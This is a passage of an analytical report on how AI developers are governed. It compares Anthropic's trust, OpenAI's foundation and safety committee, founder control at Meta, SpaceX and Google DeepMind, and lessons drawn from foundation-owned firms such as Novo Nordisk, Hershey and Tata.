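| Paul Christiano | 2023 | By early 2025 |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | After early 2025 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |
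| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |

The trust has often been short of members. When the Harvard Law Review chapter came out, two trustees had left and nobody had replaced them. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), two places were open again in October 2026 before Stubbs filled one. With only three trustees in office, a majority of two could have elected or removed directors of a company that investors expected to be worth more than a trillion dollars.

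One advantage of frequent turnover is that trustees have less time to grow close to the executives. Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from becoming the dominant goal. But some studies have found that such companies did best when the foundation's directors thought of themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. A trustee who expects to leave after a year or two is unlikely to feel that way.

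New trustees also know less than longer-serving ones. Anthropic announced Stubbs's appointment on 21 October 2026 and filed its registration statement five days later. By then, Bernanke had been a trustee for about three months. Three of the four trustees had joined since early 2025, so only Shah, the chair, had first-hand knowledge of the trust's early dealings with management. That gives Shah a lot of influence over colleagues who are formally equals.

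### The trustee who went to work for the company

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee on 21 January 2026. On 4 August, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, a job that meant leaving the trust. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Cuéllar answers to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

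Cuéllar's service in three presidential administrations helps explain why the company wanted him, since the job includes managing relations with the US government. According to Reuters, the Trump administration had at points that year blacklisted Anthropic and ordered controls around its AI. A company spokesperson described Cuéllar as a consensus builder.

The move is still awkward for a body whose main selling point is independence. For six months, Cuéllar helped choose the directors who oversee Daniela Amodei, and then took a job under her. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee, but the move may lead other trustees to hope for senior jobs at the company. Trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed again in July when it announced Bernanke's appointment, but one who hopes for such a job still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company's executives.

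A rule that trustees must wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the temptation. It would also have kept Anthropic from hiring a useful executive at a difficult time, and companies presumably make most exceptions to such rules in situations like this.

### Did the trustees influence the release of Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a new model called Mythos to the general public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was offering it by invitation to around 40 organisations, which could use it only for defensive cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start in securing important software. According to a press account, the trustees encouraged this limited release.

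If that account is right, the trustees influenced one of Anthropic's most important decisions without electing or removing anybody. This is close to how Anthropic said the trust should work.

But the trustees could have encouraged the limited release without changing the decision. The executives might have planned a public launch until the trustees talked them out of it, or they might have already decided on a limited release when the trustees told them it was a good idea. The trust would have made a difference only in the first case, but the public would have seen the same announcement in both.

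Anthropic might well have limited the release of Mythos without any trustees, because it had its own reasons to be careful. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and an attack using Anthropic's newest model would have been terrible publicity before a stock market listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also working at OpenAI in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse, and no trust was involved in that decision.

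The lack of public conflict also doesn't show that the trust has no influence. If the trust works mainly by deterrence, it could go years without a recorded objection, just as an ineffective trust could. Frequent meetings with management wouldn't settle the question either, since trustees can attend monthly briefings without changing anything.

Decisions on which the trustees and executives initially disagreed would provide better evidence. For example, the trustees could publish how often they had advised against a plan in the past year and how often the company had then changed the plan, without naming the product. Even a case in which the executives ignored the advice would be informative, particularly if the trustees then replaced a director.

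### OpenAI's committee and the three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has made two formal requests to delay a model, the best evidence so far that a mission-focused body has intervened in a particular release. Unlike Altman's dismissal, the requests didn't cause a crisis, perhaps because a delay is a much smaller demand on a company than a change of chief executive.

A request is still weaker than an order, and the committee isn't publicly known to have used its power to halt a release. Its requests may have been enough, or it may avoid confrontations it could lose. A case in which the company refused a request and the committee insisted would be the most informative.

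Before the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial, an outsider looking for public evidence of the committee's influence could easily have concluded that it had none. Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify in a similar trial, so it would be unfair to judge the two bodies by comparing the committee's two known interventions with the trust's lack of confirmed ones.

A dispute in October 2026 raised the different question of whether the committee can count on hearing bad news. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were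 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

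Deciding who is right would require knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI was justified in acting to protect confidential information, its employees may conclude that it's safer to keep quiet.

The dismissals concern the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company's managers, because the committee's part-time members depend heavily on what OpenAI's researchers and outside evaluators tell them. If those people become more reluctant to report problems, the committee may not know when to step in. The committee could ask to see the investigation and speak to the three researchers itself. Such an inquiry could stay private, as the committee's requests for delay did until the trial, so silence from the Foundation would not prove that it had done nothing.

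## How are AI companies without an independent controller governed?

At most other large AI developers, a founder or a parent company has the final say. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq four months later. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its long attempt to gain legal independence failed.

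| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | What binds it to a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | Nothing in its legal form |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk | Only Musk, in effect | Nothing in its legal form |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's management | Google's own policies, which Google can change |

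### Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Meta has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which sets out a 2026 shareholder proposal, puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 61%. If he held all of the Class B shares and no others, he would need only about 13.5% of Meta's stock to have that many votes.

Zuckerberg can therefore elect every director. The board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote out those directors and elect others who would reinstate him.

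The 2026 proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share and suggested doing so within seven years. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg together hold less than 39% of the votes, so the proposal could not pass without his support. Barchart reports that shareholders rejected all the outside investors' proposals at that year's annual meeting.

Such votes can still show what the other shareholders think. A human rights proposal at Meta's 2025 meeting won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to its supporters' count in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). If he has 61% of the votes and voted against it, the proposal won only about 18% of all votes. A board that depended on ordinary shareholders would probably worry about losing nearly half of their votes, but Meta's directors need only Zuckerberg's support to keep their seats.

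Meta is not a public benefit corporation, so its directors have no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that directors of ordinary companies must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026). The business judgment rule would still give them some room to delay a risky model.

### Elon Musk's control of SpaceX and xAI

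xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI the following February. Musk controlled all three. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both deals as transactions between "entities under common control". xAI thus got a new owner, but the same man stayed in control.

Published figures for Musk's share of SpaceX's votes vary, but all are far more than he needs to control the company. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he had about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. A month later, Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported 85.1% of the votes. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* projected about 82% after the listing.

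SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, as Meta's do, but SpaceX's Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats. Musk controls both elections, so the right to elect a majority makes no difference yet, but it would matter if he sold most of his stock. Suppose the board has nine seats and Musk holds all the Class B shares, which have shrunk to 5% of the company's shares. He would have about a third of the general vote and could lose four seats, but he would still choose the other five directors.

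Anthropic and SpaceX use the same legal device, but Anthropic gave its Class T share to outsiders with no financial stake, while SpaceX gave its version to its chief executive.

SpaceX also denies its board the usual power to dismiss a chief executive. Only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to an extract from SpaceX's filing in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026). Fund overseers objected in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his job.

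Musk's duties to SpaceX are also looser than usual. Directors normally cannot take business opportunities from the company they serve. But according to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's charter lets Musk run businesses that compete with it, so he could presumably start another AI company.

xAI once had a formal public purpose. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's effect on society every year, and xAI to publish a report. That is stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for PBCs.

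xAI dropped this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time over whether it had betrayed its charitable mission. xAI made no announcement, and CNBC's report came out only in the following year. The episode is a good illustration of how little benefit status is worth when nobody independent has to agree to its removal. OpenAI's company, by contrast, needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

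### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Verge Today, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, says they suggested giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

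Google's talks with DeepMind ended in April 2021 without an agreement. Google presumably wanted to keep control of the technology, as Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) suggested.

If DeepMind had become a nonprofit, Google could no longer have chosen its leaders by owning it, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and regarded AI as central to its future, so it had little reason to keep paying for research it might not be able to direct or use. DeepMind's founders also had a weak bargaining position because they had already sold the company. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, built their trust while they still controlled Anthropic, and investors who disliked it could put their money elsewhere.

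Internal groups review DeepMind's work instead. In 2021, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, was responsible for overseeing DeepMind's most advanced work. The names and duties of such groups have since changed. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures and works with an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board sit on an AGI Futures Council, which complements the launch reviews.

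The Launch Review forum has a more direct role than Anthropic's trustees, who cannot approve or reject a model. In the earlier example of a model that might help attackers break into power stations, the forum would routinely review the model, without anyone having to alert a part-time overseer. But the forum is part of Google, whose models it reviews, and Google could change its members or powers without outside approval.

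Google reorganised DeepMind's leadership in August 2026 without a vote by any outside trustee or foundation. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. Hassabis may well have wanted the change, since it gives him more time for science.

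Google moved a team of roughly 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. According to Digitimes' *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. It's too early to know whether they were right, but a safety team that reports to the people who defend the company in public has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings.

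A parent company can also easily withdraw its promises. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind, recalls that the company had promised never to let its AI be used in weapons. Turner campaigned inside the company against a military contract and resigned when the campaign failed. This is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, and some people would think that a US company ought to work with the US military. But employees who had relied on the promise could not legally enforce it, whoever was right about the contract.

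Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each, so they could in principle replace the board that oversees Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, a PBC that aims to automate scientific research. Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so the new company won't be entirely independent of Alphabet.

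### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has an independent Oversight Board, funded through a trust, that reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook and Instagram. The board began hearing cases in 2020, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta put $130 million into the irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back or cut the pay of members who rule against it, but the trust will need more money for the board to continue indefinitely.

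The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts and accounts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, but its recommendations about general policies are only advice. In the board's best-known case, Facebook had suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Four months later, the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

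Meta's Oversight Board could not stop the company from changing its content rules. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its policy on hateful conduct. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but could not reverse them. It also does not elect Meta's directors, so it could not replace the people responsible.

Independence from a company is different from control over it. The members of Meta's Oversight Board are fairly independent of the company but control only a narrow set of its decisions. Zuckerberg controls the whole company, but he isn't independent of it because most of his fortune is in Meta stock.

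OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Meta's Oversight Board can both make binding decisions on particular cases, but the committee belongs to a foundation that can replace the company's directors if they ignore the committee. If Meta refused to follow a decision, the Oversight Board would have to rely on publicity. A company that wanted to appear well governed could easily set up a board like Meta's for AI releases, so the first thing to check would be what happens if the company refuses to follow the board's decisions.

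### Smaller developers

Founders also run most of the smaller AI developers, though these companies disclose less than listed ones do.

- **Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, co-founded this company in 2024 and now leads it. It has disclosed little about who elects its board.
- **Thinking Machines Lab.** Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it as a PBC. According to press reports in 2025, Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined.
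- **Mistral.** The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML became the French company's largest shareholder in September 2025, but with only about 11% of it. The founders continued to run the business.
- **DeepSeek.** Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer and financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He owned about 84% of it in early 2025.

A public benefit corporation can still be controlled by its founder. Thinking Machines' directors must consider the public interest, but its founder, Mira Murati, reportedly has the final say over what they decide.

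### The case for a controlling founder or parent

One advantage of control by one person is that everybody knows who is responsible. If xAI released a model that caused a disaster, Musk could not plausibly blame the board, because he could overrule it. At Anthropic, the blame might fall on the executives, the directors, the trustees who chose most of the directors, or the founders who hold the Class F share, and each could blame the others.

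A founder can also act very quickly, withdrawing a model the same day they learn it is dangerous. Anthropic's trustees might first have to find a new director, and OpenAI's committee would have to meet and agree.

A controlling founder can also resist investors, as Anthropic designed its trust to do. In 2006, Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook, although some people around him wanted to sell. If he decided to delay an AI model for six months, Meta's other shareholders could complain or sell their stock but could not remove him. Employees would probably resist him less than OpenAI's employees resisted their board in 2023, because they are used to taking his orders. A cautious founder might therefore find it easier to stop a release than a cautious trustee would.

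Companies governed this way have good access to capital. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that SpaceX told investors its structure "will limit or preclude" their ability to influence the company. They still bought $75 billion of stock, a record for a listing at the time. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose on the first day of trading. Investors have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites data that show 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

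DeepMind has had an even easier time, because it doesn't need to raise money from outsiders. Google paid for years of research that earned little. In theory, a laboratory with a rich parent can be more patient about safety than a start-up that is running out of cash. But a parent that has spent billions on AI will eventually want a return, and competitors can put pressure on it too.

### The case against

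A founder who can resist investors won't necessarily use that freedom to protect the public. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality over the objections of many shareholders, and that investment had nothing to do with protecting the public. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's decision to hold back its most capable model with SpaceX's prospectus, which presents Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as giving users more flexibility and control. Musk could order a more cautious approach at any time, but nobody else can impose one if he doesn't want it.

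Founders and parent companies are not very independent, because they have a large financial stake in the company's decisions. Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX before its listing, so a safety delay that reduced its value by $100 billion would cost him about $42 billion. A founder that rich can afford to put other goals ahead of money, and may do so, but the person with the most to gain from a release can't reasonably be called an independent judge of whether it is safe.

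Musk's position also affects companies that he doesn't control. Axios reports that Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, has a contract to buy $1.25 billion of computing power a month from SpaceX. Depending on the terms, Musk might have the kind of leverage over Anthropic that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

Accountability is the weakest point of this form of governance. Zuckerberg's and Musk's shareholders can criticise them but cannot vote them out. Pichai can replace the head of Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, so managers at each level below the controlling founders answer to someone. But they all answer for Alphabet's results, and a manager could lose the job for being too cautious as easily as for being reckless.

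If Musk's judgment declined with age, SpaceX's directors could object, but they would need his vote to replace him. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often point out that a bad trustee is also hard to remove, but Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' approval to stay.

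## What do older companies held by trusts and foundations show?

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for more than a century. Danish data suggest that these companies last longer than others, earn roughly similar profits, and do best when only one or two people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. There have also been conflicts: one trust tried to sell its company, one foundation replaced most of a board within a month, and some trustees quarrelled with each other. But almost none of this evidence concerns a controller who held back a profitable product because it was dangerous.

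### How a foundation controls a company

In a foundation-owned company, a nonprofit holds the controlling votes of an otherwise ordinary business. Bosch, Ikea and Carlsberg are examples. Founders usually set up such a foundation late in life, give it their shares permanently, and instruct its directors in the charter to keep the company going. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, and foundation-controlled companies make up 70% of the Danish stock market's value (Hansmann and Thomsen, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018).

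Outsiders can do little about a foundation whose directors neglect their job. The directors normally choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. A government regulator can replace directors for gross violations but not for running the company badly, and private parties generally can't sue them over mismanagement. Foundation directors earn an average of about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies earn, and their pay doesn't depend on profits. Standard economic theory predicts that people in this position will oversee a company poorly.

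Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a good example of how the votes work. Its A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, and the public can buy only B shares. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* put its stake at 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes. These figures imply that about 24 of every 100 shares are A shares:

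| Holder | A shares | B shares | Share of capital | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | 24 | 4 | 28% | 244 | 77% |
| Everyone else | 0 | 72 | 72% | 72 | 23% |

Novo Nordisk could sell the public about 170 new B shares for every 100 shares that exist today before outside investors could outvote the foundation. According to the company's *Ownership and share model*, the foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, even to a generous bidder.

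Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with the same kind of ten-vote share. The Danish shares belong to a nonprofit, however, so control doesn't change hands when an owner dies, retires or leaves shares to children.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms, using data from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others. The foundation-owned firms also borrowed less, with shareholders' money financing 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at the other firms.

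The differences are smaller when foundation-owned firms are compared with family-owned firms. Foundation-owned firms still borrowed less, but they weren't significantly less likely to close or merge in a given year. On an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and all other firms 0.46. Most of this gap came from cautious financing. Among larger firms, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment.

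The survival figures also have a selection problem. Suppose 100 people start companies in the same year. Thirty years later, most of the companies have closed, and a few founders whose companies did well give them to foundations. Every foundation-owned company has already survived 30 years, while the companies that were never given to foundations include all the early failures.

Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had already reached the age of 30. By 60, 80% of the ordinary companies were gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones, so early failures can't explain the whole gap. But a founder with a strong, stable company is probably more likely to create a foundation than one whose company is struggling at 30, so the two groups may have differed before any foundation was involved. Thomsen and colleagues accept that a company's stability could partly be a cause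 of foundation ownership rather than a result of it.

Part of the gap also comes from how they measured survival. They counted a company as gone if it disappeared in a merger, and a foundation whose charter forbids a sale will rarely agree to a merger. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project behind the study. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it would be good for researchers without such funding to repeat the work.

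Hansmann and Thomsen summarise earlier Danish studies, which found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others and that their profits varied less from year to year. The larger ones did better than comparable companies, while the smaller ones did worse. These comparisons may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform, because foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of the other Danish companies, which then drop out of the stock exchange data. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms.

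Foundation control therefore doesn't seem to ruin companies, which is surprising given how few incentives the directors have. The evidence that it improves them is much weaker.

### How close should the two boards be?

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of the selection problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. They studied 110 of them in Denmark between 2003 and 2008. Some foundations had their own directors, staff and offices, but 39% of the companies had boards that overlapped completely with their foundation's.

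Companies earned 6.4% a year on their assets when no more than two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and 3.8% when three or more did. Companies did best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, sat on both boards, which usually meant one or two people. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average, but they made up only 7% of the sample.

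This pattern fits the trade-off between OpenAI's shared directors, who have to judge their own work, and Anthropic's separate trustees, who know less about the company. Hansmann and Thomsen also combined board separation with five other features, such as separate offices and outside shareholders, into an index. With each extra point, the odds that a company would change its chief executive in a given year were about 1.6 times as high, and the link appeared stronger when profits were low. Foundations that kept some distance from managers seem to have found it easier to replace them.

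Profitable companies can more easily afford separate directors and offices, so good results might cause the distance rather than result from it. But a company's index score in 1998 predicted its profits years later, while its profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score. That supports Hansmann and Thomsen's interpretation. However, board separation was only weakly significant once they controlled for the other features. The link between the index and profits also disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company, though most companies changed too little for this to be a fair test.

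Denmark's foundation-owned banks are a more worrying example. A 1988 law allowed savings banks to become listed companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for monitoring the banks badly. The Danish parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011. Many banks without foundations also failed in those years, so the overlap can't have been the only cause.

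OpenAI's two boards overlap even more than the law required of those banks. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both, if nobody has left. Anthropic's trustees are at the opposite extreme and might learn more if one of them attended board meetings as an observer, as Zico Kolter does at OpenAI. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, and an overseer who is good at noticing poor profits may not be good at noticing a dangerous model. The bank failures are more relevant to AI safety because they involved risk, but they are much weaker evidence.

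### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation decided it had been too distant from its company. Novo Nordisk had briefly been the most valuable company in Europe, but its American rival Eli Lilly was taking its customers. The foundation pushed for the early exit of the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. The foundation said it wanted to be "closer to the discussions in the company's board".

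By October, the foundation wanted to replace most of Novo Nordisk's directors, while the board had proposed adding a few people with new skills (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The foundation had enough votes to elect anyone it liked, so the board's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors agreed to leave. Sørensen said that the old board had been too slow to react to changes in the US market and had let the company expand too much. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) quotes him as calling this "a huge failure" and reports that the shares had fallen 56% in twelve months.

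Shareholders elected Sørensen as the company's chair on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement (Novo Nordisk, 2025). He also remained chair of the foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would lead the company's board for only two to three years, partly to find a long-term successor.

Some investors disliked the arrangement. The Financial Express reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason. In a BNN Bloomberg article (2025), one fund manager asked why the former chief executive had to be the new chair. But the foundation had 77% of the votes, so it would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

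OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the legal power to impose its decision in 2023, but the decision lasted only four days. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had several advantages. It supported a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, who was already in the job, and the company's staff did not threaten to leave together. Four directors elected by employees stayed on the board. Most importantly, the foundation wanted what investors wanted, which was faster growth and a higher share price. Replacing the board to withdraw Wegovy would have been much harder.

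The foundation also had its own money at stake. BioSpace reported that Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, mostly because Novo Nordisk lost value. An overseer with no economic stake, such as Anthropic's trust, might have been slower to act.

Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the Novo Nordisk case had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She wants the foundation to understand the brewer's market, have advisers ready for a crisis, and make sure the company knows of any "red lines". Anthropic's trustees could do all of this without joining the board. For example, they could tell the directors in advance which test results should always delay a release.

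### The Hershey Trust's attempt to sell

A controller can also decide to give up its control. Milton Hershey gave his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002, the trust had about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of its votes, very close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stake today. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. That July, the trustees' search for a buyer became public.

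Residents and workers feared that a new owner would close factories. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and the court issued a temporary injunction in September. The trustees soon abandoned the plan, although the chewing gum company Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion. Later that year, Pennsylvania passed a law that made it harder for such a trust to give up control of a company.

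Trying to sell Hershey may have been consistent with the trust's duty, which was to the school, because selling a risky holding at a high price can be good for a school. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick argued in 2008 that stopping the sale was wasteful, noting that Hershey's share price had jumped by more than 25% on news of a possible sale. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was a single event, and that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones average over the four years around it.

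People who want a trust to keep a company independent can't assume that it will. The Hershey trustees wanted to sell because their purpose was to support the school, and the company was a way to pay for it. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar reason to diversify, because most of its wealth is in one company. Unlike the Hershey Trust, it could presumably sell many of its ordinary shares and still appoint the directors, because that power comes from its separate Class N stock.

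### Two designs that guard against a sale

The Scott family gave the *Manchester Guardian* to a trust in 1936, partly because inheritance tax after another death in the family might have forced a sale. The Scott Trust became a limited company in 2008 and still owns the *Guardian*'s parent company outright. Its purpose is to secure the newspaper's financial and editorial independence for ever. Its constitution forbids dividends to its shareholders, who are its own directors, so they have nothing to gain personally from a sale. Because the trust is the parent company's only owner, a bidder can't buy shares from anyone else.

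The Scott Trust's purpose protects the *Guardian*, but not everything the newspaper's parent group owns. In 2014, the group sold its stake in the publisher of *Auto Trader*, which advertises used cars, and added the money to a fund that supports the newspaper. A decade later, it agreed to sell the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, although journalists went on strike over the plan. The trustees could argue that both sales served the *Guardian*, and the *Observer*'s staff had little in the trust's purpose to support their objections.

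Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, uses a different design. In 2022, its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which carry no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on environmental problems and receives the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest. The trust has to protect the company's independence and values, and nobody can sell the company without its approval. If somebody offered $3 billion for Patagonia, the trust would vote on the sale but would be entitled to only about $60 million of the proceeds, with the other $2.94 billion going to Holdfast.

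Patagonia's structure, like Anthropic's Class T share, separates control from almost all the money. But the Chouinards gave the economic rights to a nonprofit, while Anthropic sold many of its economic rights to investors. If Patagonia rejects a profitable product because it would harm a river, no outside investor loses money. The family helps choose and oversee the trust's leaders, so outsiders don't yet know how the trust would behave without its founders.

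### When the trustees of Tata fell out

A ban on selling a company does little to help when the people who control it can't agree. The Tata Trusts, a group of charities, own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company for India's Tata group, whose businesses include steel, software and Jaguar cars. The trusts can nominate a third of Tata Sons' directors, and major decisions need the support of most of these nominees. For decades, Ratan Tata had enough authority to settle most arguments. He died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata became chair of the trusts.

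In September 2025, the trustees split over whether one of their nominees, Vijay Singh, should stay on Tata Sons' board. Four trustees opposed him, and he resigned. They wanted to replace him with Mehli Mistry, who was one of the four, but Noel Tata and an ally refused. According to press reports, the two sides also disagreed about how much the nominees should tell the other trustees about the company's board meetings. Senior government ministers met leading figures from the Tata group in October. Later that month, three trustees voted against renewing Mistry's term. He left the trusts soon afterwards, but the disputes continued.

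A similar dispute could happen at Anthropic. Its trustees decide every year whether to renew each other's terms, so a majority could soon remove a troublesome colleague. This helps when a trustee is lazy, but the majority could also remove the only trustee who asks difficult questions. If the trustees split evenly, with two of four rejecting every candidate the other two propose, the trust can't fill an empty board seat or regain its majority.

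Tata's businesses carried on while the trustees argued, because their managers didn't need the trusts for daily decisions. This is reassuring if the main worry is that a divided trust will paralyse its company, but less so if the trust is supposed to restrain the managers.

### What carries over to AI companies

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since 1882, so there is little doubt that a body without ordinary owners can keep control of a company for a very long time. But most older controllers also had a large share of the company's value:

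| Controller | Share of the company's value | Control |
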